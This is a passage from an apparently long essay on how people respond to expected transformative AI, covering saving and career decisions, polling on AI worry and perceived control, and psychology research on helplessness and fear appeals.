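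At 4% a year above inflation, $1,000 grows to about $3,240 in 30 years. If there is a 30% chance that it becomes worthless, its expected value is about $2,270, equivalent to a safe return of 2.8% a year above inflation, which is worse but still reasonable. Over five years, the $1,000 would grow to only about $1,220, and if the whole risk falls in that period, its expected value is about $850. Someone with that forecast has a good reason to buy a car now instead of saving up for it.

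The effect on their pension depends on how long the danger lasts. If it passes after five years, money they need in 30 years faces a total risk of 30%, the same as in the slower case. The pension loses most of its expected value only if the 7% annual risk continues for all 30 years, which would leave a 12% chance that the savings were still useful.

Expected dollars also leave out how much the person will need the money. Suppose someone has 100 units to spend or save now and expects to earn 60 later. Savings earn no interest, and each doubling of spending is equally valuable to them. They choose the amount saved, *s*, to maximise ln(100 − *s*) plus the expected value of ln(later spending). How much they can spend later in futures where savings are worthless doesn't affect the choice, because *s* doesn't change it.

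| What the person expects | Amount saved |
| --- | --- |
| Later earnings of 60, and savings keep their value | 20 |
| The same, but with a 30% chance that savings become worthless | 6 |
| A 30% chance that savings become worthless, a 30% chance that earnings disappear while savings keep their value, and otherwise no change | 30 |

In the second row, the person saves much less because of the risk, but still saves something. In the third row, the person saves more than someone who expects no upheaval, because they might otherwise have nothing to live on. The amounts depend on invented figures, but the examples show that expecting AI to transform the economy can be a reason to save either more or less.

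The third row resembles a fear common among young people who follow AI, that they will end up in a "permanent underclass". If AI does nearly all paid work, wages disappear, and people who already own capital keep an advantage that nobody else can work their way up to. Mahajan describes students sitting in front of him ignoring the professor to message hiring managers, hoping to escape this fate. One reader of his essay thought the fear unfounded, because an underclass exists only while its labour is useful, so people will end up either immensely rich or dead. But AI could also take most jobs gradually while governments share out little of the gains. Barak doesn't expect a permanent underclass either. He argues that if economic growth per person rose well above its usual 2% a year, generous social services would be affordable, though he admits that politics will decide whether people get them.

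Modest savings might not help much against permanent exclusion. The Indian doctor thought that if a small group controlled a superintelligent AI, a person would need to be close to a billionaire to get better treatment than anyone else. But savings could carry someone through a few years without work, which was the doctor's main reason for saving. Money would make no difference if AI killed everyone or solved everything, so it made sense to prepare for the futures in which money would matter. AI could also destroy the value of particular investments, which is a reason to keep some money in cash and not stake everything on AI companies.

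Mowshowitz recommends saving most of what one would have saved anyway and treating the savings as assets for any purpose, including a chance to influence events. Americans can usually withdraw retirement money early for a 10% penalty plus tax, so it is more accessible than it looks. A reader of the pension essay adds that American retirement accounts offer some protection against creditors and that means tests generally ignore them. An employer's contribution can matter even more. If an employer matches every dollar a worker puts in, each dollar becomes two, with an expected value of $1.40 in today's money even if there is a 30% chance that both become worthless.

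Borrowing in the hope of never repaying is much riskier. Mowshowitz points out that a loan due in 2033 gives borrowers more to spend only if they don't save to repay it, which leaves them in serious trouble if 2033 turns out to be an ordinary year. He makes an exception for mortgages because they offer relatively cheap credit, though a house ties its owner to one place.

### What fear of nuclear war did to saving

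Economists have studied whether people save less when they expect a catastrophe. Slemrod (1986), in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, reasoned that a greater threat of nuclear war shortens the future people plan for and makes them less willing to postpone spending. He added measures of the perceived threat, such as the setting of the Doomsday Clock, to a standard statistical model of American saving after the Second World War. In all the tests in an earlier version, *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (Slemrod, 1982), the private saving rate was much lower when the threat seemed greater. He didn't regard these results as conclusive. One country's history includes few separate periods of nuclear fear, and many other influences on saving changed at the same time.

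Comparing countries avoids some of these problems. *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* used Gallup surveys from twenty rich countries between 1981 and 1984. Where the share of people who thought a world war likely was ten percentage points higher, net private saving was about 4.1 points lower, after allowing for other known influences. The effect seems too large to take at face value. With only twenty countries, a few unusual ones can strongly affect the result, and countries differ in ways the data may not capture, such as how much people trust the state to look after them.

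Russett and Slemrod (1993), in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, therefore used telephone surveys of individual Americans from April and October 1990. People who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving and planned to save less, even after the researchers allowed for demographic, economic and psychological differences. This is better evidence that fear affects saving, but it is still a correlation. Some people might have an outlook that makes them both expect war and live for the present, and the survey questions may not have fully measured it.

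Nuclear fear is a useful comparison because it was widespread. According to Gallup polls that Russett and Slemrod cite, 52% of Americans at the end of 1983 thought there was at least an even chance of a world war within ten years. By 1989 the share had fallen to 29%. An even chance over ten years is about 7% a year, the same as in the five-year saving example, yet Americans as a whole didn't stop saving. Perhaps many of those who gave such high odds didn't fully believe them, or thought their savings might survive a war.

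None of this research shows how people will respond to AI. AI might make ordinary people's savings more valuable, which nuclear war was very unlikely to do. The studies do suggest that a frightening forecast can change people's finances even if the feared event never happens, so it is worth checking whether a decision to stop saving comes from an estimate of the risk or from a low mood.

### Training and careers

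Training is also a form of saving, since people give up time and earnings now to earn more later. Suppose there is a 7% chance each year that AI makes an occupation obsolete. A two-year course then has about an 86% chance of still being useful when the student finishes, compared with 48% for ten years of specialist training. At 1.2% a year, the figures are 98% and 89%. Someone who takes early dates seriously therefore has good reason to prefer shorter courses, or long ones that lead to useful qualifications along the way, such as specialist medical training, which a doctor can leave after four years and still be qualified to practise.

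Whether to leave university depends on what the student would do instead. Mahajan spent the time he saved on research. Barak, commenting on his essay, encouraged him to choose his courses carefully but keep attending some, because reading advanced material without learning the foundations can lead to only a superficial understanding. A student who drops out only because a degree may lose its value gains little if the job they take instead is just as exposed to AI. *A Defence of Slowness at the End of the World* warns that people who expect AI soon can come to pity or deride anyone who makes a five-year plan.

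Advice about particular occupations can go out of date quickly. In 2023 Mowshowitz suggested learning to code. Less than three years later, someone who replied to Barak said the honest answer to students seeking career advice was "I don't know", except that they should avoid entry-level software jobs. Barak said some companies did seem to be hiring fewer beginners for work exposed to AI, but thought people with ten or fifteen years of experience might eventually suffer more, because they are less adaptable than the young and less financially secure than their seniors. Premise 4 is most plausible here, since nobody can say with much confidence which jobs will be safe in ten years.

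People can still choose between careers without knowing this. Mowshowitz's more general advice, which has held up better than his tip about coding, is to learn to use AI well in one's present job, stay flexible, and not quit a job merely because AI might one day replace it. It also makes sense to give more weight to work that will be enjoyable or useful in the next few years. People will have had those benefits even if the career ends early, whereas a miserable apprenticeship for a well-paid job in 2045 is worthwhile only if that job exists.

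### Having children

Whether to have children is a harder decision, because parents can't reverse it or consult the child it affects. Mowshowitz advises people who want children to have them. He would rather exist for a short time than never exist, and he thinks children make their parents' lives better and give parents something to protect. The Indian doctor intended to have children despite expecting that they probably wouldn't live past childhood. Someone else in the same discussion was reconsidering having children and thought they might instead devote their time to children already in their circle.

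Philosophers dispute whether a short, happy life is better for a child than no life at all, and a forecast about AI can't settle the question. But many prospective parents expect their children to reach adulthood and worry that they can't predict what kind of adulthood to prepare them for. Barak answers that people also raised families in pre-industrial times, when life was far harder. Those parents had a fair idea of what work their children would do, but they also knew that many children would die in infancy.

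A 25-year-old can wait several years for AI forecasts to agree before deciding whether to have children, and may learn something useful in the meantime. For a 38-year-old, waiting five years may amount to deciding against children, and the experts may still disagree by then.

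## How common the feeling is and how well it tracks real control

People can feel helpless about AI without working through any of the four premises. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, expects self-driving trucks to run on the interstate around the clock. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he says in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The article reports on a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow.

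Many people evidently share his unease. It is much harder to find out how many share his belief about control, because a person can want AI to slow down and also think that their vote or union could help slow it.

### Worry, pessimism and distrust

American pollsters asked about AI many times in 2026, mostly about worry or expected harm. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), a June survey, measured whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. Its larger February survey, *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), covered people's predictions of AI's impact on society. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) covers a similar question about the United States. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on research with Bentley University,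 compares the harm and the good people think AI does. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* covers emotions.

| Survey | Dates and sample | What people judged | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026; 5,119 adults | AI's impact on society over the next 20 years | 40% negative, 16% positive, 31% equally both |
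| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 February–20 March 2026; 1,330 adult citizens | AI's impact on the United States over the next 10 years | 42% negative, 17% positive, 32% equally both |
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June 2026; 3,488 adults | How the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited, 37% equally both |
| Gallup | 2026; US adults | Whether AI does more harm than good | 39% more harm, 9% more good, 52% equal amounts |
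| Rutgers University | 5 July–1 August 2026; 5,154 adults | Whether they are worried or angry about AI | 50% worried, 30% angry |

The Rutgers figures are the least certain as national estimates. A market research company supplied the participants online instead of drawing them at random, and weighting can correct only for the differences between participants and the public that the researchers know about.

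The share of U.S. adults who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has hardly moved since. Adults under 30 are the exception, with their share rising from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026 (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*).

Distrust is also common. In February, 67% told Pew Research Center that they had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop it responsibly. Only 27% of respondents in Gallup's survey trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly.

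None of these attitudes amounts to helplessness. People who distrust AI companies may campaign against them for that reason. Of those who told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that AI's impact would be very negative, 83% also said the government had done too little to regulate it, so most of them apparently thought the government could still do something. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September survey of 2,051 adults, found that very few wanted to stop AI completely and that more wanted to slow it down. People can demand a law without expecting to get it, and the low confidence in government suggests that many do. Still, these answers would be surprising if the public believed that nothing anyone does will change the outcome.

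Anger is another sign that worry and fatalism differ. The share of Americans who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in the Rutgers University survey. People usually get angry when they think somebody is to blame and could have acted differently.

The wording of a question can change poll results considerably. A pollster writing in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* found that 42% of voters expected AI to be more helpful than harmful, and 39% expected the opposite. Pew and Annenberg, which let people answer that the effects would be equally good and bad, found more than twice as many pessimists as optimists. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review by an AI policy research group, cautions that attitudes to AI have many sides and that what people mean by "AI" keeps shifting.

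### Control over AI in one's own life

In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025), 5,023 adults rated in June 2025 how much control they had over whether AI plays any part in their lives. Of these, 4% said a great deal, 9% quite a bit, 30% some, 40% not too much and 17% none. The share reporting little or no control was 57%, about the same as the 59% in August 2024, but the share who wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives rose from 55% to 61% over the same period.

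This estimate is probably accurate for many of them. In the Rutgers University survey, 31% of employed adults said their job requires them to use AI. Job applicants can rarely stop an employer from using it to assess them. There are signs of the same thing in Britain, where King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* reports that 48% of the public would rather avoid AI but only 26% say they won't use it in future. So at least 22% would rather avoid AI but don't say they will.

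But control over AI in one's own life is different from influence over where AI is going. A researcher at a leading AI company may have far more influence on the technology than almost anyone else and still have no say in whether her bank uses it. Pew asked AI experts the same question about control in 2024, in a study that covered 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts, according to eWeek. *Artificial intelligence in daily life* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 46% of the experts said they had little or no control. Experts at private companies, some of whom presumably help to build AI, were about as likely to say this as experts at universities (46% and 47%).

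Other polls ask about control by humanity as a whole. In August 2025, Reuters and Ipsos found that 67% of more than 4,400 adults expected AI to have consequences beyond our control, according to Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI*. This view is closer to premise 2, but someone could agree because they expect a few unpredictable side effects, while still thinking that people will control most of what matters.

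We can't tell from these results how many people feel helpless about transformative AI. Pew's 2025 survey sets some limits, because it covered both concern and control among the same people. Half were more concerned than excited, and 57% felt they had little or no control. At least 7% of the public must be in both groups, because the two percentages add up to 107, and at most 50% can be. Pew could calculate the exact overlap from its data, but that figure would still miss people who feel in charge of their own use of AI but powerless over its course, like the participants in the interview study who were hopeful about themselves and bleak about society.

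A better survey would ask people whether they could affect the course of AI by themselves, whether they could do so with others, and how much distress the answer causes them. Published surveys of public attitudes to AI have mostly left these questions out. Researchers who study beliefs about the end of the world have asked about personal control, though not about AI separately. Pew withheld the results of some questions from its June 2026 survey, so newer figures on everyday control may exist.

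### How animals and people become passive

Psychologists have studied helplessness in the laboratory since the 1960s. In *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock* (1967), Martin Seligman and Steven Maier put two groups of dogs in harnesses and gave them a series of electric shocks. Dogs in the first group could stop each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. Dogs in the second group got shocks that lasted about as long, but pressing the panel did nothing. A comparison group got no shocks at this stage.

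A day later, the researchers put each dog in a box where it could escape a shock by jumping over a barrier. The dogs that had been able to stop the earlier shocks learned to escape about as readily as the dogs that hadn't been shocked before. Of the eight dogs that had been unable to stop the earlier shocks, six failed to escape on nearly every trial.

Both groups had suffered similar shocks, so pain alone couldn't explain the difference. Seligman and Maier concluded that the passive dogs had learned that nothing they did affected the shocks. If their passivity reflected a belief, that belief was out of date, because the dogs could affect the shocks in the box, though not in the harness.

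In the early experiments, about a third of the dogs given inescapable shocks never became passive. Seligman and Maier also found that dogs resisted the effect if they had learned to escape shocks before receiving inescapable ones.

In *Locus of Control and Learned Helplessness* (1974), Donald Hiroto used loud noise to produce a similar effect in students. Students who had sat through noise they couldn't turn off were later worse at discovering that a simple hand movement would stop it. Students also did worse if Hiroto had told them that success was a matter of chance than if they thought it depended on skill. The second result is relevant to AI because most people learn how much influence they have over it from what others tell them.

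Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale (1978), in *Learned Helplessness in Humans*, proposed that how people explain their failures to themselves determines how far their helplessness spreads. In their account, people who blame themselves lose more self-esteem than people who blame their circumstances. People who think the cause will last expect to keep failing, and people who think it affects everything they do give up in other parts of their lives.

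The same paper distinguishes personal helplessness, in which people think others could succeed where they can't, from universal helplessness, in which they think nobody could. Bethhw, the content writer, blamed her school maths and her lack of public standing, so her helplessness was largely personal. She also felt helpless about her savings and her job search. Theusch's helplessness seems closer to universal, since he thinks AI is "going to evolve" in any case. The difference matters when judging whether the feeling is accurate. Evidence that campaigns have changed a company's conduct would count against Theusch's belief, but bethhw might accept that evidence and still think she had nothing to contribute to such campaigns.

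Studies have consistently linked this way of explaining bad events to depression. Sweeney, Anderson and Bailey (1986), in *Attributional Style in Depression*, combined 104 studies and found that depressed people were more likely to blame bad events on lasting, wide-ranging faults of their own. But most of this evidence is correlational, and depression may cause such explanations as much as it results from them.

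Maier and Seligman (2016) reversed their original theory in *Learned Helplessness at Fifty*, largely because of experiments on rats. Prolonged shock causes cells in the brainstem's dorsal raphe nucleus to release serotonin, which makes the animal passive and anxious. When a rat can stop the shocks, part of its prefrontal cortex detects this and inhibits those cells. In one experiment, researchers temporarily switched off that part of the cortex, and the rats still turned a wheel to stop the shocks but later behaved like rats that had never had control. Activating the same area protected rats that had no control over the shocks.

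On this revised account, passivity is the default response to prolonged bad events, and animals have to learn that they have control. A helpless animal may therefore only have failed to notice any control, whereas the old theory held that it had noticed, at least once, that its actions made no difference. This makes a feeling of helplessness weaker evidence that someone lacks control. Someone who reads alarming news about AI for months and never tries to influence anything could feel helpless even if they had some control, because they would have had no opportunity to detect it.

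That comparison is speculative. The rats felt the shocks, whereas most people who fear transformative AI are reacting to forecasts and a few early effects. In early experiments with dogs, the passivity usually wore off within about two days of a single session of shocks, while helplessness about AI can last for months. The rats also couldn't enlist other rats to help change the apparatus, so the experiments show how individuals react when they can't control something by themselves, while premise 2 is about what people can do together. The safest conclusion is that passivity can outlast the conditions that produced it, so its presence doesn't prove that those conditions still hold.

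### Stress and uncertain outcomes

Uncertainty itself can be distressing. De Berker and colleagues (2016), in *Computations of Uncertainty Mediate Acute Stress Responses in Humans*, had 45 volunteers play a computer game in which they repeatedly guessed whether there was a snake under a rock. Whenever there was a snake, the player received a painful electric shock to the hand, even after a correct guess. The chance of a snake kept changing, so players had to keep revising their expectations. The researchers asked them how stressed they felt and measured their sweating and pupil size.

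Stress was highest when a shock was about 50% likely, which is when the outcome is hardest to predict. Players were calmer when they were nearly certain of a shock. One common measure of this uncertainty multiplies the probability of an event by the probability that it won't happen. It falls from 0.25 when a shock is 50% likely to 0.09 when it is 90% likely, a drop of nearly two thirds.

Players never had any influence over the shocks, so changes in their control can't explain why their stress rose and fell. By analogy, someone may feel worse about AI after reading a new set of conflicting forecasts, even though their influence over it hasn't changed. In March 2026, 51% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that AI was developing faster than they had expected, so many people have recently had to revise their expectations.

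The game may also help explain why fatalism can be attractive. If not knowing is more stressful than expecting the worst, a person could feel some relief on deciding that AI will certainly end in disaster, or that nothing they do will matter. This is a guess, since the players expected a brief pain within seconds and could learn its probability over hundreds of trials. Transformative AI will arrive once, over years, and certainty of disaster may be much harder to bear than certainty of a shock to the hand.

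People differ in how badly uncertainty affects them. Psychologists use the term intolerance of uncertainty for a lasting tendency to find it unbearable that important information is missing, even when a bad outcome is unlikely. Their usual questionnaire measures two parts of it. One is a strong desire to know what will happen, which can lead people to search endlessly for information. The other is an inability to act while things remain unclear. On one item, people rate how far uncertainty paralyses them when it is time to act. Bethhw described both parts, writing that she spent her spare moments collecting forecasts and was paralysed.

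Intolerance of uncertainty seems to contribute to worry. Ladouceur, Gosselin and Dugas (2000), in *Experimental Manipulation of Intolerance of Uncertainty*, had people play a roulette game and made some less accepting of its uncertainty. Those people worried more about the result. A small experiment with a game can't show how much of anyone's distress about AI comes from this trait. But two people with the same forecast and the same influence could plausibly feel very different amounts of helplessness because one tolerates uncertainty better.

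### Whether sadder people judge their influence better

Everything so far gives reasons to doubt that the feeling tracks real control. But a well-known finding, which psychologists call depressive realism, suggests that low mood removes a comforting illusion and lets people see how little influence they have.

Alloy and Abramson (1979), in *Judgment of Contingency in Depressed and Nondepressed Students*, tested how well people judge their control, using a button and a green light. On each of 40 trials, a student chose whether to press the button and then saw whether the light came on. Afterwards the student estimated their control from 0 to 100%. The researchers had set the actual level of control, defined as the chance of the light after pressing minus the chance after not pressing. If the light came on 75% of the time after pressing and 25% after not pressing, the student had 50% control;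 if it came on 75% of the time either way, the student had none.

When students could control whether a light came on and no money was at stake, depressed and nondepressed students both judged their control fairly well. When they had no control but the light came on often or earned them money, nondepressed students tended to think they were partly responsible, while depressed students correctly thought they weren't. Nondepressed students also underestimated the control they did have when they were losing money.

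The finding became famous, but later evidence for it is weak. *Depressive Realism: A Meta-Analytic Review* (Moore and Fresco, 2012) combined 75 studies with more than 7,000 participants. The overall difference between depressed and nondepressed people was tiny, about 0.07 standard deviations. On average, both groups were too optimistic.

In *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, Dev and colleagues (2022) then repeated the light task with nearly 250 online workers and 134 students, after preregistering their methods and predictions. They measured depression and anxiety, and asked about control both during the task and at the end. They found no evidence that people with more symptoms of depression were less prone to illusions of control. These people were also no less overconfident in a separate test of how well they judged their own performance. One failed replication isn't decisive, but together with the tiny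 average effect it leaves little reason to trust low mood as a guide to how much influence one has.

Even the original result would have shown less than people often take from it. Someone who always estimates 10% control will look accurate in a task where the right answer is zero, and will be badly wrong in one where it is 75%. To show that depressed people judge control more accurately, researchers would need to find that their estimates track the actual amount of control more closely than other people's do. Alloy and Abramson varied the amount of control in some of their experiments, and depressed and nondepressed people judged it about equally well unless money was at stake.

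### Errors in the other direction

Feeling powerful is no more reliable a guide to real control than feeling helpless. In *The Illusion of Control*, Ellen Langer (1975) described selling one-dollar lottery tickets to office workers. Some chose their own ticket, and others took the one they were handed. When someone later offered to buy the tickets, those who had chosen asked for $8.67 on average and the others for $1.96, even though choosing a ticket doesn't change its chance of winning. Some of the choosers may have just liked their tickets more, so the price doesn't measure only perceived control, but many later experiments have found that people claim influence over chance events.

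People don't always overestimate their control, though. In *Keeping the Illusion of Control under Control*, Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011) varied how much control participants had and asked them to estimate it. Participants with very little control overestimated it, and those with a lot underestimated it. The researchers suggest that this is to be expected when people are unsure, because most mistakes will be too high if actual control is near zero and too low if it is near 100%.

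Applied loosely to AI, this suggests that ordinary citizens may be more likely to overestimate their influence, while some officials and researchers at AI companies underestimate theirs. Feelings of helplessness would then be least accurate among the people whose choices matter most. But control in the experiments ranged from 0 to 100%, and almost everyone's control over AI is near the bottom of that range. The chances in the earlier examples of voting and campaigning ranged from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion.

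People cannot feel the difference between very small chances of influencing an outcome, so they have to estimate those chances from evidence. A vote in New Hampshire in 2008 was about a hundred times more likely to decide the presidency than one in New York, but voters in New Hampshire probably did not feel a hundred times more powerful.

### How much weight to give the feeling

A feeling of helplessness is evidence of low influence only if it is more common among people who lack influence than among people who have it. Suppose someone thinks a particular effort has a 50% chance of being useless, and then notices that they feel helpless about it. If 80% of people in useless efforts feel helpless, and so do 60% of people in useful ones, the feeling should raise their estimate to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or about 57%. If only 20% of people in useful efforts felt helpless, the estimate should rise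 to 80%.

Nobody has measured how common helplessness about AI is among people with influence over it compared with people without. Conflicting forecasts, a low mood or a long spell of bad news can make people in either group feel helpless, so the research makes it more plausible that the feeling is similarly common in both. Feeling helpless should therefore only slightly change most people's judgement of how much influence they have.

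A feeling of helplessness deserves more weight when it comes from experience. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, argue that people can trust an intuition when their surroundings are regular enough to be predictable and they have had the chance to learn those regularities through practice and feedback. A lobbyist who has worked on fifty technology bills may have a sound sense that the next one is hopeless. Her judgement is less reliable for an international treaty on superintelligence, because nobody has experience with one.

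People misjudge their control even in the button task, which gives them 40 trials and an immediate answer each time. People trying to influence transformative AI rarely get that many attempts or such quick feedback. A campaigner who writes to a legislator may wait a year for a vote and never learn whether the letter mattered.

Some smaller efforts give quick feedback. Bethhw had read forecasts for weeks but, by her own account, had not offered her skills to anyone working on the problem, so her feeling of helplessness was weak evidence about what she could contribute. If ten organisations had refused her offer to edit for them, she would have had a real reason to think that those ten didn't need her.

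## Whether dread leads people to act or to withdraw

Feeling helpless can change what someone does even when the feeling is poor evidence of how much influence they have. If enough people stop trying because they expect to fail, they can bring about the failure they expected.

### How fatalism can fulfil itself

Predictions about a campaign can affect whether it succeeds, because its success depends partly on what people expect of it. Most predictions, such as a forecast of rain, don't affect what they predict.

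Suppose a campaign for an AI safety law needs 60 volunteers, and 100 people might help. Twenty of them will join whatever the others do. Another 20 will join once they see 20 people taking part, 20 more once they see 40, another 20 once they see 60, and the last 20 once they see 80. The first 20 bring in the next 20, and so on until all 100 have joined.

Suppose five of the first 20 decide nothing they do will matter and stay home. Only 15 people take part, so the next group, which was waiting for 20, doesn't join. The campaign fails with 15 volunteers instead of 100, and the five can point to the failure as proof that they were right.

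Unlike the idle argument, which is simply a mistake, this belief comes true because people hold it. That can happen only if the effort would otherwise have worked. If the law had no chance even with 100 volunteers, the five were right. The belief also has to keep people from acting, and some people act against poor odds out of duty or anger. Confidence can cause the same failure as fatalism if people stay out because they expect others to win without them.

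Someone who looks only at a failed campaign can't tell whether it was hopeless from the start or failed because people gave up. To find out whether dread makes people give up, researchers have to change what people believe and then see what they do.

### Why people need to believe in a response

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, an influential theory of how people react to frightening messages. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the reaction depends on how severe people think the threat is and how likely they think it is to affect them. It also depends on whether they think the recommended response works (response efficacy) and whether they think they could carry it out (self-efficacy).

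When people see a threat as serious, they try to reduce the danger if they think they have an effective and manageable response, and try to reduce their fear if they don't. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* gives the example of drivers who persuade themselves that they can text safely. People can also avoid the subject, reject the message or play down the risk, according to *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*.

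Applied to AI, the theory predicts that people who hear that AI may kill everyone, but hear of nothing they could do about it, will tend to stop listening. Fatalism might also be a way to reduce fear, since someone who is sure that nothing will help no longer has to look for something to do. This idea is consistent with the theory but not part of it.

Three meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, support telling people how they can deal with a threat. Witte and Allen (2000) found that frightening messages changed behaviour most when they also gave people strong reasons to believe the recommended response would work, and produced the most defensive reactions when those reasons were weak. *Appealing to Fear*, by Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015), combined studies of more than 27,000 people. Messages that included a statement about efficacy had about twice the effect of messages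 that didn't (0.43 standard deviations compared with 0.21). But Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired. The evidence that offering an effective response helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that fear without one makes people withdraw.

Frightening health messages may work without advice because people often already know what to do. Anyone who reads that smoking kills knows that they could stop smoking. Few people know of a comparable response to transformative AI, so fear alone may be less likely to make them act. Most health advice is also about protecting oneself, which people can do without help from strangers, but someone who wants to change the course of AI has to believe that enough other people will act too.

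Even in familiar situations, fear doesn't always change behaviour. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, a meta-analysis of experiments from 1990 to 2011, found that threatening messages frightened people but did not reliably improve their driving. One explanation it discusses is that people learn from fear mainly after the event. A driver who frightens herself by overtaking on a dangerous bend learns not to do it again. People can learn this way from small AI accidents, but not from one that kills everyone.

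The threat of nuclear war resembles the threat from AI more closely, because individuals can't remove it by changing their own habits. *The Threat of Nuclear War* (Tyler and McGraw, 1983) studied antinuclear activists and survivalists, who prepare to live through a war. Activism was correlated with the belief that citizens could help prevent a war, and survivalism with the belief that people could survive one. Campaigning may have strengthened the activists' belief that it worked. Still, the comparison suggests that what people do about a threat depends on which response they think will work, as well as on how much they fear it.

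### Gloomy messages about climate change

The largest experiment on this subject is about climate change. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 ways of encouraging people to respond to climate change. According to the data paper, *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration*, 258 researchers collected responses from more than 59,000 eligible participants in 63 countries.

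One of the 11 methods was a gloomy text about the effects of climate change, designed to arouse negative emotions. It increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, more than any other method. The researchers also gave participants a tedious number-checking task and paid for trees to be planted in return for completed pages. None of the 11 methods led people to do more of this work, and several, including the gloomy text, led them to do less.

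This result fits Witte's theory if the text frightened people without persuading them that a few trees would help. Sharing a post takes seconds and lets people pass on their alarm, whereas checking numbers takes patience. But participants may just have been tired after reading and responding to the text. Despair can't be the whole explanation, because methods that weren't gloomy also reduced how much work people did.

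Telling people how they contribute to the problem doesn't necessarily help either. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, another comparison of climate messages, found that feedback on people's carbon footprints didn't change their behaviour, although major environmental agencies promote such feedback.

### Telling people when AI will arrive

If dread of AI moves people to act, those told it will arrive sooner should be more eager for government action. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this in March 2024 by randomly dividing 2,440 American adults into four groups, according to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Three groups read that experts expected transformative AI to cause job losses, and each was given a different arrival date: 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth group read no forecast.

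Forecasts with earlier dates generally didn't make people more concerned about job loss than forecasts with later dates. They also didn't increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast and compared them with the fourth, which hadn't, the forecast readers were somewhat more concerned about unemployment, but their views on policy were no different.

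Only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about job loss. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) suggests that this date may have seemed more credible than an imminent one. If so, many participants never believed the earlier forecasts, and the experiment can't show how they would have reacted if they had. The experiment was also too small to detect modest effects. If its four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. On a yes-or-no question that splits opinion evenly, chance alone could easily produce a five-percentage-point difference between two of them.

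Unlike these participants, someone who has spent months reading about timelines probably believes the forecasts and has seen far more than one short text. The experiment is good evidence that announcing an early date does little to change the general public's views on policy, but much weaker evidence about people who already dread AI.

### Telling people that AI will take jobs

Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026), in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, found signs of withdrawal. In survey data on 37,079 people in 38 European countries, people who thought AI mainly replaces human work were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology than people who thought it creates work. Both differences held after the researchers adjusted for political, social and technology-related factors.

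Experiments with 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and 1,200 in the United States tested whether believing that AI will replace human labour changes people's attitudes to politics. Some participants read about a future in which AI replaces workers, and others about one in which it creates jobs. Those who read about replacement reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and less willingness to engage politically with future AI developments.

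This comes close to showing that fatalism is self-fulfilling, because people who expected a bad future became less willing to help shape it. But the researchers didn't test whether the cause was helplessness or something else, such as anger at politicians. They also compared a bad future with a good one, so some of the difference may have come from the good future making people more willing to engage.

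According to the University of Vienna, Granulo thinks people's beliefs about AI could change if they heard that its path is not predetermined and that democratic choices can shape it. This message is worth testing, but the experiments compared predictions about jobs, so they don't show that it works.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports different results from a larger experiment. In October and early November 2024, the researchers surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Participants read one of three statements by a fictitious politician, or none. The optimistic statement predicted new jobs and promised policies to promote AI. The pessimistic one predicted job losses and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one described both possibilities and promised both kinds of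 policy.

The researchers then asked participants whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org. In the group that read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% would sign a petition. The changes below are relative to that group.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Were willing to sign a petition |
| --- | --- | --- |
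| Optimistic | Down 2.6 percentage points | Down 3 points |
| Balanced | Up 4.0 points | Down 3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | Up 6.7 points | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement therefore made people want more from politicians but didn't change their willingness to act themselves. According to the paper's subtitle, politicizing AI reduces the potential for mobilization, but only two of the three statements had that effect.

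When a politician promises to deal with a problem, people may see less reason to act themselves. This is the overconfidence in the volunteer example, where people stay at home because they expect others to succeed. It would explain the results for the optimistic and balanced statements. With the pessimistic statement, greater fear of job losses might have offset the effect. The experiment can't test this explanation because all three statements included a promise.

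### Extinction compared with other worries

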